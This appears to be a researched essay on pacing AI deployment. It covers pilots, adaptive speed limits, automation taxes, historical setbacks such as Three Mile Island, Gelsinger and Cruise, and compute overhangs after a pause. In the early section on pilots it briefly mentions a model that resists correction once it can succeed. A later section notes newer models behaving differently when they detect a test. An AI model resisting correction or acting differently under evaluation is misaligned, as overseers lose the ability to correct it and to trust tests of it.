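Laboratory tests work well when the thing under test behaves the same way outside the laboratory. Gans gives drugs, medical treatments and building codes as examples. Developers can also learn a lot about some dangers of AI by testing before release. Anthropic, for example, could measure how well Claude Mythos Preview attacked Firefox without giving criminals access to the model.

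Tests are less informative when the harm depends on how people respond. Laboratory tests can show that a chatbot writes a passable essay, but not whether pupils who have one will stop studying or use it as a tutor. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, adds misinformation and the replacement of workers to the harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. For such harms, the informative pilot is the right comparison, provided that a school or firm can abandon the technology if the pilot goes badly.

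The case of the uninformative pilot applies to harms that small-scale use cannot trigger, such as two from the last section: a model that resists correction only once it can succeed, and the gradual loss of human influence as AI replaces workers. For these harms, a successful pilot is weak evidence of safety, and the −18.1 in the example comes from treating it as strong evidence.

A small pilot also doesn't limit the damage from some kinds of misuse. If one person with access to a model could use it to start a pandemic, a pilot with a tenth of the users would not reduce the damage to a tenth. In the invented example, a pilot that risks the full loss of 1,000 is again worth −18.1, even if it reveals the truth, because it does so too late to prevent the loss. For this kind of danger, who has access matters more than how many people do, which is a reason to give a model to vetted organisations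 first.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator rarely knows in advance which of these cases applies, and some lessons require both use and time. For example, a drug's slow side effect appears only after patients have taken the drug for years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore allows for both learning by doing and learning by waiting. In its model, a company chooses how far to develop or deploy a technology in each period and can never go back. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than the public because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much more risk it is willing to take than the public.

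One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can roll out the technology in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and revises it as evidence arrives from use and from the passage of time. The company is free to choose any level below the cap, with no tax or subsidy.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives the public a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might know and every appetite for risk their model allows. The company might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows. In that case the regulator could do no better than to choose the pace itself, so no rule can guarantee the public a better outcome than that.

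Under the speed limit, the company's private knowledge can improve on the path the regulator would have chosen but cannot make the result worse. If the company always goes up to the cap, the technology follows the regulator's path. If the company stops short, it has seen a reason for caution strong enough to restrain even a developer more willing than the public to take risks, so the public is better off too.

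A tax offers no such protection because, unlike a hard cap, it may not stop a company that has become hopeful enough. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a tax on research could fail when the company learns only by doing. The company becomes a little more hopeful each time it advances without an accident. It may always be just hopeful enough to pay the tax and continue, even though a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider this pattern natural when harms are rare and extreme, such as a pandemic caused by biotechnology, because a long run without accidents encourages false confidence.

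The adaptive speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator never reaches a point where it would do better to replace the rule. This matters because a company that expects the rule to change may speed up or hold back to influence the new one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best worst-case guarantee.

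Any other rule with the same guarantee must set the same caps and can differ only in the payments it attaches to staying below them. Unlike the plain cap, some of these rules would in effect reward a company for moving closer to the cap. Once the company was partway there, the regulator would want to cancel the reward, because it would encourage the company to continue even if it had bad news.

The drawback of this guarantee is that a company with good private evidence of safety must still wait until the regulator is convinced, so a regulator that learns slowly may hold back a safe technology for years. The cap is also only as sensible as the regulator's beliefs. The model has only one company, so it leaves out pressure from rivals. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it. They note that the result still holds if waiting also gives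 people time to reduce the danger, as safety research does in Gan's model.

They are not calling for an immediate slowdown either. In June 2026 they wrote that the six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter now seemed premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from building them. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach the following month.

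### Slowing automation so that workers can adjust

Gradual adoption can make sense even when the harm is already fully understood. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2022) examines technologies that replace workers, who then need time to find other jobs. Everyone may be better off in the long run, but the displaced workers lose income first.

Lehr and Restrepo's 2024 version applies the model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States. The evidence they use implies that only 2.7 percent of the affected workers moved to other kinds of work each year, so about half would still be in the shrinking occupations after 25 years. The affected workers' incomes fell by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been to tax automation technology at 7.5 to 10 percent from 1985 to 1995, then phase out the tax as fewer workers remained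 to protect. The tax would have eliminated these workers' overall loss of welfare, which Lehr and Restrepo estimate at 1 to 3 percent.

Paying the displaced workers directly would be better still and would remove the case for the tax, but they are hard to identify. The United States has a programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade, but Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that its payments rose by less than one cent for each dollar of income workers lost to trade.

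Lehr and Restrepo also distinguish a tax on using a technology from slower progress in the technology. Both protect wages for a time. A small tax discourages only the uses that were barely worthwhile and raises money that the government can give back to people, whereas slower progress makes every use more expensive and raises no money. Even without a tax, they found no gain from slower progress in automation. Their argument therefore supports slower diffusion but not pacing the frontier, which is the reverse of what many signatories of the July 2026 statement want.

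Slower automation may also make the economy more efficient. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, find that a government should slow automation even if it does not want to redistribute income, and calculate a welfare gain of 4 percent. In their model, displaced workers move slowly to new jobs and cannot borrow enough to support themselves in the meantime, and firms ignore this hardship when they decide how fast to automate.

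In *Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI by comparing two routes to the same final amount of automation. Going from 10 to 90 percent of eventual adoption takes 14.6 years on the slow route and 4.4 years on the fast one. Retraining programmes have a limited number of places, so the fast route creates a longer queue, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8 to 26 percent. For the fast route to be worth it, AI would have to raise labour productivity by 7.2 percent at full adoption, or by 12 percent if time outside work is given no value.

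These figures are model results, not measurements, and they depend on how much retraining the economy can provide. Levy Yeyati sets that capacity at the peak flow of displaced workers on the slow route, so at the peak of the fast route people lose their jobs more than three times as fast as the system can retrain them. With the largest capacity Levy Yeyati considers, the productivity gain needed falls from 7.2 to 3.4 percent. A government that expects rapid automation could therefore expand retraining in advance instead of slowing adoption, though adding instructors and training places takes time.

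A pilot would probably not reveal this problem, because if only a few firms automated, the workers they displaced would quickly find retraining places. The queue for retraining would form only when most firms automated at once.

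## Whether a gradual transition can also be a faster one

In most economic models of adoption, gradual deployment makes the transition safer but longer. Some of its supporters think a gradual transition may take no longer overall, because a hurried one is more likely to stall.

People who think a gradual transition can also be a faster one have in mind a technology whose capabilities grow faster than the safeguards and institutions around it, until it causes an accident or a social shock such as sudden mass unemployment. In their scenario, governments then ban some uses, victims sue, and customers and investors lose trust. Adoption stalls, perhaps for years after engineers have fixed the original fault.

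The sequence can stop at any point. A fast transition may happen to avoid serious accidents, or governments may respond narrowly and briefly. For example, the export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026 lasted only a few weeks.

### When caution saves time

A gradual path is faster on average if the expected delay it avoids is longer than the time that caution adds. The expected delay it avoids is how much it reduces the chance of a serious setback, multiplied by the length of the setback. The hypothetical cases below assume that a setback lasts six years.

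| Path | Years without a setback | Chance of a setback | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 40% | 5 + 0.4 × 6 = **7.4** |
| Gradual, and caution prevents most setbacks | 6.5 | 10% | 6.5 + 0.1 × 6 = **7.1** |
| Gradual, but caution prevents few setbacks | 6.5 | 30% | 6.5 + 0.3 × 6 = **8.3** |

Caution adds 1.5 years in both gradual cases. Reducing the chance of a six-year setback by 30 percentage points saves an average of 1.8 years, but reducing it by 10 points saves only 0.6. The gradual path is therefore faster on average only if caution reduces the chance by more than 25 points. The length of the setback matters just as much. If it lasted four years instead of six, the fast path would take 6.6 years on average, and the gradual path with the 30-point reduction would take 6.9.

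Even when the gradual path is faster on average, it usually finishes later than the fast path. The fast path has a 60 percent chance of taking only 5 years, and the gradual path always takes longer than that. In hindsight, people who chose caution would therefore usually seem to have wasted 18 months.

The calculation also leaves out the harm accidents do to their victims, so a gradual path could be worth choosing even if it were slower. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, but the histories of other technologies give some idea of how long setbacks last and to what extent caution could have prevented them.

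### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The radiation released was well below safety limits, and thirty years later nobody had attributed a death or illness to it (Csereklyei, 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*). Even so, customers cancelled nearly 100 orders for American reactors, and no company started building a new one in the United States for about 30 years.

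Much of this would probably have happened without the accident. Construction starts had been falling worldwide since 1977. The industry already had too much capacity, and high inflation and interest rates had made large plants very expensive. Csereklyei compared 31 countries between 1965 and 2009 and found that Three Mile Island had no worldwide effect on construction starts, though an earlier analysis by Fuhrmann had found one.

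In Csereklyei's data, the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 reduced reactor construction worldwide, though in some regions the effect faded after ten to thirty years. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, estimate that yearly growth in the number of operating reactors fell by 0.3 to 0.7 in the average country and by 0.7 to 1.2 in democracies, which had most of the world's reactors.

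They also found that the fossil-fuel industry took advantage of the public's fear. After Chernobyl, but not before, members of the US Congress tended to cast fewer pro-nuclear votes when they received more money from the industry. An accident may therefore cause a longer setback if a technology has powerful competitors.

The American figures are weaker evidence of Chernobyl's effect than they first appear. The number of operating reactors kept rising after Three Mile Island and stopped rising only after Chernobyl, but companies started no new reactors after 1979. Those that opened in the 1980s were already under construction, and growth would have stopped once they were finished, even without Chernobyl.

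Demand had slowed as well. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* cites an official 1974 projection that the United States would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have covered its actual consumption. Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives* reports an estimate that the panic after Chernobyl led to nearly 400 fewer new plants worldwide. That estimate is probably too high because it assumes earlier trends would have continued.

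Nuclear power is also the clearest case of caution causing delay without adding much safety. Countries that stopped building reactors burned more fossil fuel, and Makarin and colleagues estimate that the extra air pollution led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide. They warn against taking the figure literally and could not estimate how many lives were saved by avoiding further meltdowns. But utilities also kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and older reactors have more accidents.

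Some of the delay came from the approval process. US regulators take six to seven years to approve a plant, and regulators often add requirements during construction. Makarin and colleagues also cite an estimate that Germany's decision to close half its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident cost society three to eight billion euros a year, because power companies burned more fossil fuel instead.

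Supporters of caution can blame these losses on an accident, while opponents can blame them on the overreaction to it. Neither American nor British caution could have prevented Chernobyl, which resulted from Soviet design flaws and negligent operators.

### Gene therapy

Gene therapy treats disease by giving patients working copies of faulty genes, usually carried into their cells by a modified virus. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an American teenager who controlled his metabolic disorder with diet and drugs, died four days after receiving such a virus in a safety trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019) quotes the biochemist Jennifer Doudna recalling that his death made the field mostly go away "for at least a decade."

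Judging by the number of new trials, the collapse was less complete. Hanna, Rémuzat and colleagues (2017), in *Gene therapies development*, counted 117 new trials worldwide in 1999. The number then fell and did not pass its 1999 level until 2008, when it reached 120. It fell again before rising to 163 in 2015. Hanna and colleagues attribute the declines to reports of patients harmed by the treatments, including children who developed leukaemia in a French trial.

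The slump in gene therapy lasted much longer than the formal bans. In January 2003, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) halted trials of the type linked to leukaemia, then eased the ban in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The stigma remained in the mid-2000s, when one pioneer, Richard Jude Samulski, told people that he worked on "biological nanoparticles," according to Science News' *How gene therapy overcame high-profile failures*.

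Part of the delay was technical, because the viruses were not safe enough. Safer ones became available from 2007, according to *20 Years of Legislation*. Europe approved its first gene therapy in 2012, and the United States approved Luxturna, for an inherited form of blindness, in late 2017 (PLOS, *Gene therapy update remembering Jesse Gelsinger*, 2019). Researchers would have needed safer viruses even if Gelsinger had lived, so his death does not account for all of the delay.

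But the accident did change which viruses researchers studied. James Wilson, who led the institute that ran the trial, had been using a virus that entered cells efficiently but could provoke a dangerous immune response. He then switched to a safer type and tried to make it more efficient. He later blamed the field's early trouble on a "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic." If researchers had been more patient, they might have started on the safer viruses years earlier.

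Some of the missing precautions would also have taken very little time. The researchers had not told Gelsinger that earlier patients had suffered side effects or that similar viruses had killed two monkeys, and they went ahead even though tests showed that his liver was working poorly. Across the field, 691 volunteers had died or fallen ill in the previous seven years, but researchers had promptly reported only 39 of those cases. With the invented six-year setback, a precaution that adds two months saves more time than it adds, on average, if it lowers the chance of the setback by 3 percentage points. Gene therapy therefore best supports the claim for precautions that take little time.

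### Driverless cars

Cruise and Waymo, which both ran driverless taxis in San Francisco, offer a more direct comparison. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which struck and trapped the victim. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists unsafe vehicles and Cruise's misrepresentation of safety information as the reasons. Cruise then halted its robotaxis nationwide.

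IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis* reports that General Motors (GM), Cruise's majority owner, had spent nearly $10 billion on the company since 2016. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. GM (2024) blamed growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and did not mention the accident. The suspension had probably made all three problems worse, since Cruise lost months of service while its main rival kept growing.

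Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, kept its permits. Its paid rides rose from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Waymo weekly paid rides Q4 2026*. It served 14 cities by September, according to Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026). It often admits a limited group of riders in a new city before opening to everyone. In San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, for instance, Waymo announced full public access in October, after carrying hundreds of thousands of riders (*From the road*, 2026).

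Waymo's success shows that small steps are compatible with rapid growth, but not that they caused it. Waymo may simply have had better technology. California also punished Cruise partly for misleading officials, so honesty may have mattered as much as pace.

Waymo's approach hasn't protected it from every setback either. In November 2026 California banned its cars from freeways after they had driven into construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). But the ban covers only freeways, whereas Cruise lost its whole driverless service.

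### When one company's accident stops everyone

Cruise's accident did not stop Waymo, but Gelsinger's death set back researchers who had nothing to do with the trial, and Chernobyl set back reactor builders in other countries. Caution saves a developer much less time if a careless rival can set back the whole industry.

Suppose that four AI companies each account for 10 points of the 40 percent chance in the invented example. If one company made itself perfectly safe, the chance would fall to 30 percent, which would save 0.6 years on average but add 1.5 years of delay. If all four cut their share from 10 points to 2.5, the chance would fall to 10 percent and the gradual path would be faster for all of them. Caution may therefore save time when the companies cooperate but not when one acts alone.

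AI companies already seem to share some of this risk, since US officials' worries about Anthropic's models carried over to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### Signs of a backlash in 2026

Opposition to AI grew more organised in the autumn of 2026. In September, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on pupils' use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium covers all pupils, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

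The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) argues that the bill would cover much more than superintelligence. Congress has not passed the bill.

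On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites the company leaders' warnings about AI.

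So far this resistance has not stalled AI. The bill and the lawsuit may both fail, and the school bans leave adults free to use AI. These events also fit the expected sequence only loosely, because the opposition began without a catastrophe.

Slower development of frontier models also might not have prevented all of this opposition. A school that objects to chatbots writing homework is objecting to existing models, so delaying stronger ones would help it little. Slower adoption in classrooms might have helped more. The lawsuit, however, is about future models, and its supporters might have less reason to sue if the companies slowed down.

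IFP, an American think tank, warned in an August 2026 report on automated AI research that if serious harms appeared, a public backlash might push politicians to adopt badly designed measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would slow risky research but also take computing power away from useful work.

IFP proposed preparing a narrower response in advance. If automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research and to spreading existing AI more widely. IFP thinks progress could still be much faster than it is today, and that reducing the risks may be necessary to sustain it. It acknowledges that the case for pacing is largely qualitative, and has no estimate of how much using a threshold would lower the chance of a backlash.

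### How much change society can absorb

Caution could also cause little delay because people may be unable to use new capabilities as fast as developers produce them. Firms have to rewrite contracts and retrain staff, students have to finish courses they began under different expectations, and legislatures take years to pass laws. Some advocates of a slowdown guess that an economy needs five to ten years to adjust to something like the first ChatGPT. If so, a stronger model that arrives a few months later brings more disruption and danger but little extra benefit. The queue for retraining in Levy Yeyati's model is one such limit on how fast people can adapt.

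The volunteer maintainers in Project Glasswing had already reached the limit of how many flaws they could handle, so a model that found twice as many would have done them little immediate good. Mozilla, which had more staff, could use much more of what the model found. This limit varies widely between organisations, and a pace slow enough for the least prepared would hold back the others.

Critics of the argument reply that using AI drives firms to adapt to it. Few firms reorganise their work around a tool they do not have, so withholding a model may only postpone the adjustment. Firms also don't have to adapt to every generation. One that first adopts AI this year can go straight to the best model it can afford, and may need fewer changes than with a weaker one because there are fewer mistakes to catch. If it had adopted the weaker model first, it might now have to scrap the procedures it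 built to catch those mistakes.

Some benefits also need very few people to adapt. A small research team could use a stronger model to find a promising drug while most of the economy was still adjusting to an older model, although the drug would still need clinical trials.

The reply is most convincing for skills that people learn by practice, and less convincing for courts and training programmes, which need staff and money as well as experience. They can benefit from a delay only if someone expands them before the stronger model arrives.

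The answer changes how far caution must reduce the risk of a setback. Suppose people would have needed nine of the 18 months in the invented example to catch up anyway. Caution then causes a net delay of only nine months, and to break even it has to lower the chance of a six-year setback by 12.5 percentage points. If people start adapting only when they get the model, the net delay is the full 18 months, and caution has to lower the chance by 25 points.

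## Computing power left unused during a slowdown

A slowdown could make the later stages of the transition faster and more dangerous. If developers stop training stronger models while chip factories keep running, the progress they postponed may arrive all at once when training resumes. The unused resources that build up in this way are called an overhang.

Suppose companies stop training models above a certain size, by choice or because a government makes them. Meanwhile, data centres install newer chips, and researchers find ways to get the same result with less computing power. When the pause ends, a company can immediately begin a training run far larger than its last one. Its next model then skips levels of capability that people would otherwise have had months to study.

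If available computing power doubles every six months, there is four times as much at the end of a one-year pause as at the start, and 64 times as much at the end of a three-year pause. If better methods also halve the computing power needed for a given result each year, the one-year pause ends with the equivalent of eight times as much.

Without the pause, developers would have used the same increase in computing power gradually, so the pause doesn't make any capability arrive earlier. But people lose the time they would have had with the intermediate models.

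The term also has an older meaning. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it for a situation where enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems when somebody first develops the software, so many of them probably appear at once. A pause could lead to this too, because a company could use the same chips to train a larger model and then run more copies of it.

### How fast computing power is growing

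OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, doubling roughly every six months, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimates from chip production that the world's total has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The table applies some of the institute's growth rates to a hypothetical two-year pause, assuming the pause doesn't change them.

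| What grows | Growth per year | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar spent on AI chips | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| Total computing power of the world's AI chips | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4 times | 16 times |
| Computation used to train frontier language models | 5 times | 25 times |

The last row shows how much larger the biggest training runs would have become without a pause, which is roughly the upper limit on a rebound. Epoch AI's estimates imply that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 25 times as much computation to train as GPT-4, released in 2023. A two-year pause could therefore be followed by a single jump of about that size.

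The computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, during the boom that followed ChatGPT, but has grown only about 2.5 times a year (doubling every nine months) since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the world's total AI computing power will gradually slow to match.

### Whether progress would catch up

The size of the jump depends on how much lost time developers can make up. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes for overhang*, compares two simple models. In one, a developer that has paused returns to the level it would have reached without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old pace, so a one-year pause delays everything by a year. Stein-Perlman expects the truth to lie between them. Developers learn from each training run how to do a larger one, so a very large run goes worse if they have skipped the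 sizes in between.

How quickly a developer could catch up after a pause also affects another objection to pausing, that whoever pauses will lose their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, lists both this objection and the concern about a sudden jump in capabilities, but the two partly conflict. A developer that could catch up quickly would also regain its lead quickly, unless a rival did something irreversible in the meantime. If it could not catch up, it would lose its lead but cause no sudden jump. Critics can reasonably fear some of each outcome, but not both in full.

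### Short timelines with a slow takeoff

OpenAI drew a broader conclusion from the overhang argument, writing in its 2023 essay on planning for AGI that many of its staff considered short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations.

The argument is that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer because developers have more time to learn from each generation of models and can use it to help check the next. Starting soon is supposed to make such a takeoff more likely because little computing power lies unused and only a handful of companies would have to agree to slow down. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* illustrates the danger of starting late with a scenario in which researchers invent language models when the hardware of the 2030s already exists.

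Supporters claim only that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely. They need not think short timelines are good in themselves. A slow takeoff that began decades from now would be safer than one that began soon, because people would have longer to prepare.

The point about coordination has weakened since 2023, when the leading companies were all Western. Chinese developers are now only some months behind, so a lasting slowdown would probably have to include them.

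The point about unused resources has held up better. When companies spend little on AI, they can suddenly spend much more. That is harder now that annual spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion, about 3 percent of US GDP. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could take up most of the world's AI computing power within about five years if they keep growing faster than the industry. After that, their computing power could grow only as fast as total production.

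The thesis also holds only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. Suppose a six-month pause now leads to a rebound that shortens takeoff by three months. The world gains six early months and loses three late ones, for a net gain of three months. This leaves it worse off only if a late month is worth more than twice as much as an early one.

Time for safety work might be more useful later, when AI models are more capable. A decade ago, safety researchers did not know that the most powerful AI systems would be language models, and much of their early work turned out to be of little use. Legislators also tend to respond to systems they can see. But some work takes years no matter how capable the models are. New researchers need training, results build on earlier results, and people can learn a lot about how AI works internally from very small models.

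Some people who tentatively accepted the thesis in early 2023 still wanted to slow down, because they thought takeoff had already begun. Their reasoning is stronger now that companies believe they are close to automating AI research. The valuable period that hurrying was supposed to lengthen may already have started. If so, the premise is now a reason to slow down, although a badly designed slowdown could still end in a jump.

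### Why a gradual takeoff might come sooner

*For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* makes the related argument that AGI would arrive sooner if takeoff were gradual than if it were sudden, assuming AGI is equally difficult to build in both cases. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes useful well before it reaches AGI, so it speeds up research and attracts money and staff to the field. In a sudden takeoff, AI is of little use until it crosses some threshold, so researchers have to reach that threshold without its help.

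Suppose AGI takes 100 units of research. Researchers who complete five units a year need 20 years. If increasingly useful AI lets them complete five units in the first year, six in the second, seven in the third and so on, they need just over ten years.

The conclusion depends on what the comparison holds fixed. One commenter on the post imagined a sudden and a gradual takeoff in which AI gets halfway to AGI on the same date. AGI then follows at once in the sudden takeoff but takes years longer in the gradual one. Another pointed out that gradual progress does not speed up development if investors are already spending as much as researchers can use.

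The post concludes that a gradual takeoff would bring AGI sooner. OpenAI argues the reverse, that bringing AGI sooner would make takeoff more gradual. Davidson's model counts against OpenAI's view, because an early arrival could be a sign that AGI is easy to build and that takeoff will be fast.

### The 2023 dispute over a pause

Critics challenged these ideas in 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause. Nora Belrose (2023) argued in *AI pause will likely backfire*, part of a debate on the EA Forum, that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. Belrose expected any realistic pause to cover only some Western countries and to exempt hardware, because graphics processors, the main chips for AI, have many other uses.

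Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years. AI systems would then become 16 times faster over a ten-year pause and 256 times faster over 20 years. Existing models would also become more capable during the pause, because cheaper chips would let them try more ideas and check their own work.

Lifting the pause gradually would reduce the jump, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage it. As countries that had not paused caught up, pressure would grow to lift the restrictions at once. Belrose also opposed a global pause, arguing that the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

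Belrose also objected that a pause would confine safety researchers to models like GPT-4, which Belrose considered already well aligned. Later events partly support this, since newer models have faults that researchers probably could not have studied in GPT-4, such as behaving differently when they detect a test. But those faults also suggest that aligning stronger models is harder than it seemed with GPT-4, which is a reason to want more time.

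In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a critic defended a pause as a stopgap until stronger international regulation was possible. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap does not mean an agreement will follow. With very low confidence, the essay *We're not ready* supported a ban on training larger models even if it did nothing to slow progress in hardware or algorithms, because it would show other countries how serious the threat was.

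*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, argued that an overhang reduces the time people have with advanced models only if developers use it up faster than takeoff would have happened anyway. Many who worry about overhangs already expect takeoff to last only a couple of years. An overhang would greatly shorten that period only if developers used it up within months, or a year at most. The essay argued that this is unlikely because larger training runs also need new infrastructure and staff.

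One commenter answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. Three generations of graphics cards, each four times better than the last, would give 64 times as much computing power for the same money. Better algorithms would contribute another factor of 64, and companies' willingness to spend twice as much each year would contribute a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about 32,000.

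The hardware figure is far too high. Epoch AI reports that AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, or a factor of 2.2 over three years. Using that factor lowers the total to about 1,100. The factor of 8 is also doubtful, because it assumes that companies would keep doubling their budgets for training runs they were not allowed to carry out.

### Who would keep buying chips

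A pause might also slow the growth of computing power. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70 percent a year, so rising budgets contribute more to growth than better chips do. Those budgets depend on how much money companies expect AI to earn. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that uncertainty about returns already keeps companies from building much faster, and a pause would probably add to that uncertainty.

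The world's AI computing power tripled in 2025. If a pause began at the end of that year, companies kept their spending on chips flat, and chips became 30 percent better, total computing power would grow by a factor of 1.9 over the next year. If companies halved their spending instead, it would grow by a factor of 1.4. Lower investment would therefore shrink the overhang considerably but not eliminate it, because companies would keep their existing chips and continue to add some.

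However, a narrow pause might barely reduce demand for computing power. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of companies' computing budgets for research and development that went to the final training runs for their released models at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to work such as experiments and generating training data.

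OpenAI also spent about $1.8 billion on running its models in 2024, according to Epoch AI, so final training runs took only about 7 percent of its total computing budget. A rule that stopped only those runs would have left OpenAI with a use for nearly all its chips that year, though the split may have changed since then. The five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so demand from other buyers matters too.

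These figures also imply that companies have a large reserve of computing power even without a pause. OpenAI could have made its final training runs several times larger in 2024 by diverting chips from customers and experiments, but it had better uses for them. The AI Futures Project's proposal to set aside 70 percent of computing power for outside customers would create a similar reserve. The chips would stay in use, but companies could return them to training as soon as the rule ended.

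The AI Futures Project calls computing power "dry tinder" when an agreement keeps it out of frontier development, because it could cause a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The danger is greater for international agreements, which could last longer than domestic rules. The group has proposed a plan for destroying chips if such an agreement collapses.

OpenAI's purchases of computing power are hard to reconcile with its warnings about overhangs. It committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Even if chips that OpenAI uses immediately do not form an overhang, its orders help to pay for factories and data centres that would still exist during a pause. By OpenAI's own reasoning, then, rapid buying now makes a later slowdown riskier. A company mainly concerned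 about overhangs would want chip production to slow along with training.

### Looking for overhangs in history

If pauses commonly led to overhangs, there should be examples in other technologies. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where development was interrupted from outside and then rapidly caught up, but found no good examples.

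The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not resume in earnest until 1963. By then, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft, and once drivers put them in cars, the record rose rapidly for two years. It then stalled again, just short of the pre-war trend.

Nuclear power shows how large a full catch-up would have to be. Construction costs were falling in the 1960s, before stricter regulation. If lifting the regulations brought costs down to where that trend would have taken them, nuclear power would become about a million times cheaper, while even its advocates hope only for a factor of ten.

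Heninger suggests that overhangs are rare partly because temporary bans seldom end completely. American scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and soon resumed many of them, but under stricter rules. A ban can also drive away investors and talented staff, and reduce demand for the technology's inputs.

Commenters proposed the US Navy as a counterexample because it expanded enormously after treaties had limited the major navies between the world wars. Heninger at first saw a possible overhang for the United States in the tonnage figures, but concluded that the data were unreliable and that naval tonnage depended mostly on the international situation.

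The search is only moderate evidence about AI. AI Impacts published it, and one reader objected that many technologies advance only as fast as researchers improve their designs, whereas AI may be limited mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper. The land speed record is also more relevant to AI than it may seem. Jet engines improved during the pause because air forces wanted them, and almost none of the demand came from racing drivers. A ban on final training runs alone would similarly leave chipmakers with most of their customers, but a ban that halted most commercial AI would not.

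### Pausing chips as well as training

Governments could prevent much of an overhang by limiting hardware too. Belrose considered this politically difficult, but US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a bill, in 2026, for a moratorium on building data centres. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht opposes such a moratorium and expects that it would crash the AI market. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* instead proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build.

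Factories and data centres are hard to hide, and nobody can quickly make up for a chip factory that opens five years late. But useful work would lose computing power too, as IFP warned.

Better methods would also accumulate while hardware was limited. The AI Futures Project warns that even if companies had to stop all frontier training, they might stockpile training data and keep making their models cheaper to run. Such gains can be large. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

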